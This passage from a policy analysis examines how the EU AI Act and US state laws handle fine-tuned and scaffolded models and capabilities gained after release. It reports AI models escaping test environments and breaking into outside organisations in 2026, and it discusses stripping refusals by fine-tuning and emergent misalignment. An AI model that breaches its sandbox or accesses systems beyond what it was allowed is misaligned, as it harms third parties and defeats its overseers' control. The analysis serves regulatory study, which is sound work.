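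This test would cover many changes that require few resources. Hacker and Holweg would count fine-tuning on biased or dangerous data, and removing safeguards by altering the weights. They would normally exclude custom instructions and retrieval systems, which fetch documents for a model to read, unless these created a major risk. A retrieval system for an ordinary company archive wouldn't count, but one that searched a nuclear regulator's files might. By the same logic, a scaffold that greatly improved a model's hacking could count, though they don't discuss agent scaffolds separately.

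They set a high bar for applying the rules for model providers to changes that don't alter a model's weights. In one example, a factory's assistant retrieves an outdated manual and a worker gets hurt. They would leave this case to liability law, because testing the model wouldn't reveal that the manual was wrong. They would apply the rules for model providers only where the possible consequences were catastrophic.

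The scan's weakness is that it finds only the risks somebody thinks of. Hacker and Holweg use emergent misalignment to show that compute is a poor guide, but it is also a problem for their own test. Before the research on flawed code, few engineers reviewing a set of flawed programs would have listed praising Nazis as a possible failure of a model trained on them. The modifier also performs the scan and has an interest in finding nothing.

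They may treat reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback too broadly. They would generally count it as a substantial modification unless testing showed a stable risk profile, even though companies often use it to make models safer. A firm could then take on a provider's duties by trying to improve its model's behaviour.

For testing, they propose what they call federated compliance, which divides the work between the companies involved:

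1. The maker tests the original model on standard benchmarks and documents the results.
2. The modifier runs the same tests on the changed model, and further tests for its particular use.
3. Both compare the results to see where a problem came from.

Suppose someone modifies a model to make a chatbot that assesses car insurance applications, and the chatbot discriminates. If the original model discriminates in the same way, its maker is responsible. If only the modified version does, the fault probably lies in the modifier's data. Comparing the two models would be better than arguing about percentages of compute, because it tests what caused the discrimination.

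The comparison requires access to the original model, so Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository where makers deposit reference copies. A maker that didn't take part could face a presumption of liability, which it could rebut with documents or by showing evidence to a neutral third party. They consider storage feasible, since model files range from gigabytes to terabytes. Security would be harder, because a store of the leading companies' weights would be a very attractive target for thieves. Open-weight models, at least, already have public copies.

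Hacker and Holweg accept that the full version of their scheme could be too expensive for small companies, though they don't estimate its cost. Those firms could do a consequence scan, follow codes of conduct and fill in template documents. Substantial modifiers would have to evaluate risks in proportion to the change before release, but wouldn't take on every duty of an original maker. Beyond the AI Act, Hacker and Holweg want every new provider to count as a new manufacturer under EU product liability law, so a wider test would also expose more companies to claims for damages.

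### Judging a model by its behaviour

Another option is to measure how much the model has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) explores this approach. It is a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and does not represent the Commission's position.

Their preferred method compares capability profiles. Testers score both versions of a model in each of four broad cognitive domains, then add up the differences, ignoring whether each score rose or fell. If the scores change by 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 1.0, the distance between the versions is 1.3. The modified version would count as new if this distance exceeded some threshold. Small changes in the same direction add up under this measure, so a chain of modifiers couldn't hide a large change by dividing it into steps, as long as testers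 compared the result with the original.

The other method compares the two versions' answers to individual test questions. It adjusts for the fact that two good models will often agree simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the versions agree no more than two independent models of the same accuracy would. If the versions agree 85% of the time and would agree 60% of the time by chance, the similarity is 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63. The full measure also accounts for the probability each version assigns to every possible answer.

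Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because general-purpose models are supposed to be good at many things, and a profile picks up broad changes. That makes sense for deciding whether a model is new, but much less sense for catching danger. They say a model would not count as new under a profile if it had only improved at a few specific tasks, but those tasks could be writing attack code or planning work with pathogens. Comparing answers on a carefully chosen hacking or biology test would be more useful for catching such changes, although it would miss dangers nobody had chosen a test for.

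Capability profiles can also miss a change in what a model tends to do. A model can lose its refusals or become misaligned while its capabilities stay about the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a "propensity profile" to address this, but leave it for future work.

As things stand, both methods would also miss scaffolds. The study classes prompting, scaffolds, tools and repeated sampling as techniques that don't modify the underlying model. It leaves open how far regulators should take such components into account, which would require testing the whole system.

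The table applies the tests to six changes. The entries are judgements because no one has tried either alternative in practice and the study sets no threshold.

| Change | One-third rule | Hacker and Holweg | Capability profile | Answers on a targeted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary company data | No | Usually no | Probably not | Probably not |
| Removing refusals by fine-tuning | No | Yes | Probably not | Only if the test covers refusals |
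| Fine-tuning that improves only hacking | No | Yes, if the scan finds a major risk | Probably not | Yes |
| Accidental broad misalignment | No | Only if someone suspects the data | Probably not | Only with the right questions |
| Adding an agent scaffold | No | Only if it creates a major risk | No | No |
| Training on half as many tokens again | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |

The "No" entries for the one-third rule refer only to its compute test. The broader wording about significant change might still cover the forms of fine-tuning that use little compute.

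Pacchiardi and colleagues expect behavioural testing to be "moderately burdensome". A large company would mostly have to rerun benchmarks, but the recruitment firm could easily spend more on tests than on fine-tuning. The total cost would also be large, because Hugging Face alone hosts thousands of modified models. Most of those tests would only confirm that a model's use hadn't changed, for example that a coding assistant was still used for coding.

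The study therefore considers proxies that are easier to measure, such as compute, cost and the amount of data. To test them, researchers would fine-tune several models with a common method, vary its settings, and measure how much the models' behaviour changed. If a proxy predicted the change well, regulators could base a threshold on it. The Commission bases its one-third threshold on an "expectation" that modifications above it will be significant, and cites no such experiments.

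These experiments are well worth funding, but they may not produce a single reliable number. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that removing skills from a model is much easier than adding them, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects. They also doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour.

A mixed rule looks more practical than testing everything. The Commission could keep the one-third threshold for ordinary modifications and list a few changes that take little compute but that it normally considers significant, such as selling a systemic-risk model with its safeguards removed. Companies could check the list without running benchmarks. The rule would still not cover scaffolds or accidental misalignment.

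### Has the threshold changed since 2025?

The one-third rule appears to be unchanged. The Commission's FAQ still gave that figure in April 2026. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a separate AI Office FAQ on modified models and mentions no new threshold. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary, and it can amend or withdraw them without new legislation.

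The 10^25 threshold, which sets the fallback figure for systemic-risk models, has faced more pressure to change. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their companies. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, though tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

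Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would also affect modifiers, because the fallback figure for systemic-risk models would rise tenfold, to 3.3 × 10^25. Models between the old and new thresholds would leave the systemic-risk class unless the Commission designated them individually. Someone who retrained one of those models heavily enough to become its provider would then have to document the new data, but would not have to test what the model had learned from it.

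## How would a regulator learn of an ability that appeared after release?

A regulator would most likely hear about a new ability from the company that made the model, or from news of the damage the ability had done. EU law has several reporting channels, but most can be used only after an accident or an attack. The people who learn of a new ability first, because they wrote the scaffold or did the fine-tuning, usually don't have to tell anyone.

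| Channel | Who acts | Who receives the information | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of high-risk systems (Article 72) | The system's provider | The provider itself | Nothing; it runs throughout the system's life |
| Incident reports on high-risk systems (Article 73) | The system's provider | The national authority where the incident happened | A serious incident |
| Incident reports on systemic-risk models (Article 55) | The model's provider | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident |
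| Monitoring of a model's use (code of practice) | Makers who signed the code | The maker, then the AI Office if its risk report no longer holds | Nothing; it continues after release |
| Expert alerts (Article 90) | The Scientific Panel | The AI Office | Reason to suspect an EU-level risk or an unrecognised systemic-risk model |
| Information requests and evaluations (Articles 91 and 92) | Providers of general-purpose models, on demand | The Commission | The Commission's own decision |

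### Monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep collecting and analysing performance data and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that some of this data may have to come from other companies. The recruitment firm can see the rankings its tool produces, but only its customers know whom they interviewed and what else they connected the tool to.

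This monitoring should detect when a ranking tool becomes less accurate. It is less suited to finding new abilities, because the provider checks the tool against requirements for its assessed purpose. If a customer's scaffold let the tool search the web for applicants and email them, the provider's accuracy figures might not change.

Logs might reveal more, since high-risk systems must automatically record events that could point to a risk or a substantial modification. But as Schnurr notes, a provider that accesses its base model through another company's service typically can't see that company's logs. The evidence of a single unusual event may therefore be spread across several companies.

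Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, and less for a death or an infrastructure disruption. A customer that notices a serious incident must tell the provider first and then the authorities. The provider must also investigate and correct the fault.

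If a scaffold makes a system far more dangerous, no one has to report it until something goes wrong, because a gain in ability does not count as an incident. A report on one employer's tool may still protect applicants to other employers. But regulators will not learn much under either article before December 2027, when the rules for Annex III uses start to apply.

Suppliers also have no separate duty to help with the investigation. If the recruitment firm suspects that the base model caused the problem, the model's maker has to help only as far as Article 25(4) requires. Under that provision, suppliers of high-risk systems must agree in writing what information, access and assistance they will give. Schnurr suggests that suppliers should also pass on news of incidents in other systems that use the same component, and the industry could set up a shared incident database, as aviation and cybersecurity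 have done.

The EU's general law on market surveillance applies to AI systems in every tier. On Schnurr's reading, it obliges providers to inform the authorities if they have reason to believe that their system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The office agent's vendor could therefore have to report a danger before anyone came to harm, even if the agent isn't high-risk. But the vendor can only report a danger it knows about, and it has little chance of discovering one that arises in a customer's private scaffold.

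### What the makers of models can see

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These duties already apply but, like those in Article 73, they require a report only after harm occurs.

Makers can detect an ability earlier through their own monitoring. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check requests and answers for signs of misuse, which is how Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign. If a signatory of the code finds that its model can do much more than it had assumed, it may have to update its risk report to the AI Office even if nobody has been hurt. This is probably the EU's best regular channel for learning of abilities gained downstream.

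Monitoring by a model's maker covers only part of what customers do. The maker sees the text that reaches its model but may not see the agent's other tools and models. If an agent uses one company's model to plan an attack and another's to write the code, each maker sees only one of the two tasks. Many customers also reach models through cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, and the maker may have no contract with them. Closer monitoring would help, but it would mean reading more of the confidential material that businesses send.

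### The Scientific Panel

The European Union's Scientific Panel can alert the AI Office without waiting for an incident or a company's report. *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024) allows it to send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

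The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics. They include Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who worked on the study of how to recognise a modified model as new, and Matthias Samwald, who helped lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter. Members like these would probably notice a researcher's published scaffold that greatly improved a model's hacking, but they would be much less likely to hear of one that a criminal group kept secret.

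The panel also has limited powers. Under its rules on EUR-Lex, at least a simple majority of members must support an alert. The panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, according to a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, but it can't demand them itself. After an alert, the Commission may investigate but doesn't have to.

The panel also started late. In July 2025, MLex reported that the Commission was relying on the panel's alerts to find possible violations during the year before the Commission's own enforcement powers began. The Commission announced the panel's appointment on 1 June 2026, ten months into that year (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

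### What the Commission can demand

On paper, the European Commission has strong powers to investigate models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission can use them, and took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

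Access to the weights matters most for detecting abilities that emerge after release. With a copy of the model, the Commission's experts could fine-tune it or run it in scaffolds its developer never tried, instead of relying on the developer's choice of tests.

The Commission can use these powers before it opens a formal case. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage. So the law allows the Commission to act before harm occurs, provided it knows which model to examine.

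Staffing is the more immediate problem. Before the enforcement powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In July, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced a call to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate AI, aiming to have it ready by 2027 (Virkkunen, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). A team of 40 might test a few leading models thoroughly, but it couldn't keep up with every new scaffold. It will depend on tips, including the complaints that the Act allows companies building on a model to file against its provider.

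Authority over the finished products is divided as well. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision of AI systems, including some whose model comes from the same corporate group, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. The AI Office will normally supervise both OpenAI's model and any agent OpenAI builds on it, while a national authority will normally supervise an office agent that a small vendor builds on the same model. Evidence about one model could therefore be split among authorities in several countries.

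### Who tells the original provider?

Much of this depends on makers and vendors knowing what others have done with their products. Schnurr finds that the Act doesn't appear to require anyone who modifies a system to notify the original provider. A modifier that becomes the provider of a high-risk system must register it in an EU database. The original provider could discover the change there, but only if it searched the database and the entry made clear which product the new system came from.

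It is also unclear whether providers must watch for changes themselves. Schnurr doubts that a company serving many customers through an API could monitor all their uses, and thinks that even a company with few customers may have little idea how they have integrated its system. The company behind any part of an agent can be just as uninformed. For example, a search service may become part of a recruitment system because an agent calls it during a task, but the company that runs the service would see only an ordinary search.

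Article 25(2) requires the original provider to give information and other help to a customer that turns its system into a high-risk one, but it doesn't require the customer to report abilities the system gains after release.

Even this duty disappears if the original provider has clearly forbidden such changes. If the office agent's vendor forbids its use in recruitment and a customer adapts it to rank applicants anyway, the customer has a reason not to tell the vendor, since that would mean admitting it had broken the terms of use. The vendor avoids an unwanted burden but loses a chance to learn what its product can do.

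Article 25(4), which covers suppliers of components, has no such exception, so it is unclear whether a vendor that forbids high-risk uses could still owe cooperation as a supplier. Schnurr would limit the supplier's duty to cases where it has a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning that system. Each supplier would then collect the information it needed from its own suppliers through its contracts with them. A supplier could exclude high-risk uses, but not if its marketing or other conduct showed that it had accepted them.

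This is a sensible way to avoid hundreds of separate agreements, and it would spare suppliers not involved in high-risk products. But the chain would break wherever there was no contract, and the proposal mainly helps high-risk providers get information from their suppliers. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), which summarises both papers, also calls for clear rules on how companies notify each other of modifications. Those rules would do more to help a model's maker, and eventually the AI Office, learn of new abilities.

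### Why open-weight models are harder to watch

The maker of an open-weight model doesn't have even a partial view of what others do with it. The maker may learn of a new ability only if the person who modified the model publishes the result, writes about it or causes an incident that somebody traces back to the model.

The recitals for the EU's new bans on sexual deepfakes suggest that providers who keep control of a system, for instance by offering it through a website, could track misuse and offer ways to report it. When misuse comes to light, the corrective measures a provider must take depend partly on how it released the system, and the recitals mention open-source releases as an example. This is fair to the provider, but it leaves nobody monitoring the copies on other people's machines.

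The Commission's powers don't solve this problem. It can easily obtain the original weights, since anyone can download them, but it lacks information about thousands of modified versions and the scaffolds around them.

Sites that host models could give regulators some of the information they need. CERRE (2025) argues that the Act "barely contemplates" these intermediaries, although they could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information. Hugging Face, for example, can see which models people upload, how they label them and which become popular. Regulators could test a few of the most popular derivatives for dangerous abilities, but they would still miss models that people mislabelled, shared elsewhere or never uploaded.

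### The first enforcement test

The Commission's powers had their first real test within months. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face after escaping a testing environment. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that month, it explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, and found no attempt to hide what they had done.

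Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered external evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape.

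Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that the office asked how companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and whether they follow the evaluators' safety recommendations. According to Stanciuc, the Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU.

The Commission had not opened a formal case as of 6 December, and Bloomberg reported that it might wait until January to open any. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing the replies". Opening a case wouldn't mean that either company had broken the law. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. The companies could also argue about timing, since OpenAI disclosed its break-in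 before the enforcement powers began on 2 August. The duties had already applied for almost a year by then.

These incidents test the Act's rules for models, not its use tiers. The Commission is asking how the makers assessed and contained their models, and it doesn't need to show that anyone intended the models for a use in Annex III. The incidents also provide little evidence about whether regulators can detect downstream gains, since the makers were running the tests themselves and the break-ins came to light largely because the companies disclosed them. If a stranger's scaffold around a downloaded model had done the same thing, there might have been no company with records to disclose.

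### Does the Act apply to tests before release?

Article 2(8) may give the companies a defence, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", which Article 3(57) defines as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the Act.

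On one reading, the exemption covers the break-ins, because the companies were testing their models and meant the tests to stay inside a closed environment. Tests that leave that environment by accident do not, on this reading, become real-world testing. The definition of real-world testing also fits these events poorly. It refers to systems rather than models, and to checking conformity for an intended purpose, whereas a hacking exercise looks for dangerous abilities.

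The opposite reading starts from the fact that the agents entered real organisations' computers. If the companies' intentions decided the matter, the Act's rules would apply to a developer that carefully planned a real-world trial but not to one that let an agent out by mistake. Article 55 also covers risks that arise from a model's development. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Virkkunen had said in July that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market, so at least some of the duties must concern work done before release.

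The wording of Article 2(8) gives the companies the better argument about the tests themselves, but the exemption may protect them less than it seems to. It covers testing only before release, so it wouldn't help with a model already on sale. If a company released the model later, the Commission could ask whether its risk assessment had been adequate, and a break-in during testing would be important evidence. The exemption matters most when a company never releases the model, and the victims might then have to rely on criminal law and claims for damages.

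Article 2(6) of the Act separately exempts pure scientific research, but a company would find it hard to use that exemption for a model it planned to sell.

The answer will also affect the more ordinary tests that developers often run before a full release, such as putting models on public comparison sites like LMArena, trying them on a random share of existing users, or giving selected customers a private preview. Schnurr warns that counting all such tests as real-world testing could be very burdensome, while too generous an exemption could undermine the Act. Article 60 allows real-world tests of high-risk systems but requires a testing plan, registration, official oversight and participants' informed consent. General-purpose models have no equivalent, so a preview could either fall outside the Act or trigger all of a provider's duties at once. Previews also show developers early which tools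 and scaffolds customers will add, so a rule that discouraged previews could make some downstream capability gains harder to find before release.

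## Would rules aimed at models, companies or modifiers catch more?

Rules aimed at model makers would catch more of the capability gains from agent wrappers than use-case rules do, because a wrapper around a hosted model depends on a company that can see how people use the model and cut them off. No type of rule works well against cheap fine-tuning of an open-weight model. The law can bind whoever does the fine-tuning, but the authorities may never find them, and the model's maker can act only before it publishes the weights.

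Two invented cases show where the designs differ. In the first, a hobbyist downloads an open-weight model, spends $200 fine-tuning it until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and posts the new weights online. In the second, a three-person security firm pays for access to a closed model and builds an agent wrapper that makes it far better at breaking into networks. The firm sells the agent to companies that want to test their defences, and one customer uses it to attack somebody else's network.

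### The case for regulating use

In February 2026, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published an essay called *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. Its most useful idea for catching capabilities gained downstream is that regulators would rely on control points such as app stores, cloud services and payment systems instead of inspecting every developer. A product that reaches many customers usually needs at least one of these, whatever model it uses and whoever modified it.

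Control points would work fairly well against the security firm, which has to collect money from customers and probably rents servers. They would hardly affect the hobbyist, who gives the weights away and can run them at home. The hobbyist might rent chips for the fine-tuning, but a $200 job looks like thousands of harmless jobs, and Goemans and colleagues doubted that cloud monitoring would be viable on the required scale.

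The best place to control a wrapper is the model maker's own service, because the agent stops working when the maker closes the account. But a rule that requires the maker to watch for hacking, whatever its product is for, isn't really use-case regulation.

The essay also adds a tier for dual-use hazards, meaning functions that can do both legitimate work and serious damage. This would fill a gap in lists like Annex III, which omits hacking and biological design. Adding the tier is also a partial concession that regulators can't rely on stated use alone, because a dual-use tool's stated purpose may be innocent. To decide whether a product belongs in the tier, someone has to find out what it can do, and check again after a customer fine-tunes it or adds tools.

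### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic argument against rules aimed at models in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that most questions about misuse can't be answered without knowing who is using a model and for what.

Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into opening a harmful link or file. The email may just mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, so they would put most defences elsewhere, such as in email scanners.

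Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that spotting misuse afterwards would be much easier than building safety into a model. The 2025 espionage campaign largely supports this prediction, because the model lacked the context to refuse the attackers' small tasks, and Anthropic caught them by monitoring accounts.

The same case shows a limit of their argument. Anthropic could watch the accounts only because it ran the model on its own servers. Nobody can do this for the hobbyist's copy, so what the weights contain matters much more there. Data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* made some dangerous knowledge hard to restore, and that protection is a property of the model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, takes the middle position that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it.

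Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Their judgement that open models add little risk in finding software flaws has held up badly since agents began breaking into real companies.

Their essay gives little support to rules that depend on a declared purpose. They want outsiders to test what attackers could achieve with the best available tools, because a developer that builds a powerful hacking setup may only discover a danger it can't fix. They would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. That duty would cover the security firm's agent, and the hobbyist's model if a company offered it online, but not copies on private machines.

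### What use rules cost

Use-case rules can also be expensive, although people often defend them as the lighter option. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for systems that could materially affect someone's access to work, credit, insurance and the like. It would have exempted small businesses from the requirements on users.

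The bill's definition of a decision included small steps leading to the final decision. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the advert. Even drafting the job description with a language model could have counted. A court might have rejected such readings, but a cautious company would have had to pay for legal advice.

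Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that users can deal with dangers that arise in training. If a model tends to deceive people, an employer using it is unlikely to notice and may itself be deceived. This is a good objection to relying on users alone, but it is weaker for wrappers, because whoever connects an agent to an inbox knows something about the risks this creates that the model's maker doesn't.

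### Do California and New York count fine-tuning?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments signed in March aligned most of the New York law with California's.

Both laws apply to "frontier models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), this total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same wording.

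The duties, however, fall on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on it to pass the threshold. The natural reading is that companies count only the computing they do themselves.

Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold, so the company is a frontier developer. If a second company does the reinforcement learning instead, the finished model is the same, but neither company has used more than 10^26 operations, so it may be a frontier model that has no frontier developer.

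Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them. That is sensible for a company with a very large training budget, since the definition leaves some room for argument. The hobbyist doesn't need to check, because even the billion-token fine-tuning job from the earlier example, at 4.2 × 10^20 operations, would have to be about 240,000 times larger to reach the threshold. The security firm doesn't need to check either, because it has done no training.

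The original RAISE Act would also have covered models distilled from a frontier model, which is one cheap way to produce a capable model. The amendments removed that clause.

### How far ahead must the makers look?

The two state laws mostly exempt modifiers, so they can catch downstream capability gains only through the original developers. Large frontier developers (with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators. These developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model.

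The laws' definitions can cover wrappers and fine-tuning. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or combine with other software, and catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable risk that this deployment will materially contribute to a disaster. A maker that ignored obvious scaffolds would therefore have trouble defending its assessment. The laws exclude harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

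Beyond that, the maker decides how thoroughly to test the model. Unlike the EU's code of practice, neither law requires testers to fine-tune the model or try it in several scaffolds. A customer's new wrapper does not by itself require a new assessment either. The maker decides, in its own framework, when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

The threshold for catastrophe is also high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York within 72 hours. The 2025 espionage campaign would probably not have qualified under either law, because Anthropic reported no injuries and no damage on that scale.

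Neither law requires a licence to publish a model, but New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and pay towards the regulator's costs before they develop, release or run a frontier model in the state. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), the state's registration portal opened in November and companies must register by 1 January. Fines can reach $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

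The March amendments also removed two stronger provisions from the RAISE Act: annual independent audits and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois's legislature, by contrast, passed a bill requiring annual outside audits of large developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The governor signed it in July (WGLT, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*), and it takes effect in 2027. An annual audit could reveal whether a company keeps up with new scaffolds, though possibly many months after a scaffold appears.

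In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged the main gap. They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute meets the first criterion well, which helps explain why legislators keep using it despite its weaknesses.

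### What SB 1047 would have done

California came close to adopting a broader rule in 2024. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that September, would have treated some modified models as new ones. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Neither of the two cases comes close to that threshold, which would cost about $83 million to reach at the prices assumed earlier for the EU's one-third rule.

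The more important difference was the original developer's duty. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 1047 also covered derivatives of a model and required developers to take steps against downstream misuse, whereas SB 53 imposes no downstream liability on developers. Under the vetoed bill, the maker of a large open-weight model would have had to consider what the hobbyist might do with it before releasing it.

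The bill would have caught more, but it would have required open-weight developers to take precautions against strangers whose work they could neither see nor stop. It required only reasonable care, so developers would not have been responsible for every misuse. A developer could still have decided that keeping its weights private was safest, which would have hurt the researchers and small firms that depend on open weights.

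### Should the law follow the company instead?

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a training compute threshold is the wrong trigger altogether. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in the same month that SB 1047 was vetoed. The model gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from reasoning for longer when used. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding but almost certainly used too little training compute for the bill to cover it.

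They add that an agent system can combine many models. For example, a developer might have a powerful agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own safety test, but a wrapper that lets the agent consult the weaker model would create a danger that neither test would detect. Dozens of small models outside the law's scope could also do more together than one large model that it covers.

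Even training compute is hard to measure. Regulators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and learning that continues while customers use the model. States could decide differently, so a model might be covered in one state and exempt in another. The risk is serious because state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). California and New York have so far avoided such a mismatch by using the same definition.

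A trigger based on dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose a trigger based on the company. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

They compare this with finance, where a product's risk depends on how the firm behind it behaves from day to day. A bank's failure can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank, whereas a drug normally stays the same after it leaves the factory. A hosted AI model is more like the financial product, because its maker keeps changing the model, its safeguards and the conditions of access.

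Company rules would work fairly well for the security firm's agent. The firm spends far too little to be covered, but the maker of its model probably is covered. A regulator could require the maker to check who its customers are, watch for attacks and test new kinds of scaffold as they appear. These duties would run continuously, so nobody would have to decide whether the firm's scaffold had created a new model or a new purpose.

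A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes a similar case for a "safety management system" with continuous evaluation in real use, on the grounds that anyone can hardly predict what a system might do with a tool that did not exist when regulators certified it. Ongoing supervision shortens the time between a new tool's appearance and the first proper test, though it does not make the tool's effects predictable in advance.

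Whether rules aimed at companies are enough depends on who builds the most dangerous systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the frontier companies, or firms working for them, to build and control the most widely used systems. OpenClaw is a counterexample, since none of the leading model companies made it. Its users can also choose their model, so if one company closes a user's account, the user can switch to another company's model or run an open-weight model at home.

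The hobbyist's model is a harder case. A large American developer would have to consider such fine-tuning before releasing the weights. But a foreign developer might spend less than $1 billion or ignore an American regulator, and anyone in the United States could still download its model. A spending threshold also exempts small teams that find a cheap way to produce a dangerous ability, and that possibility is why downstream gains are worrying.

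Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want company rules to replace all others, and the state laws already combine the approaches. SB 53 identifies models by their training compute and the largest developers by their revenue, then regulates much of what those developers do as organisations, including their internal use of models, security and treatment of whistleblowers. A spending test in place of the compute test would cover companies that get dangerous abilities from smaller models, but it would not apply directly to the hobbyist or the security firm.

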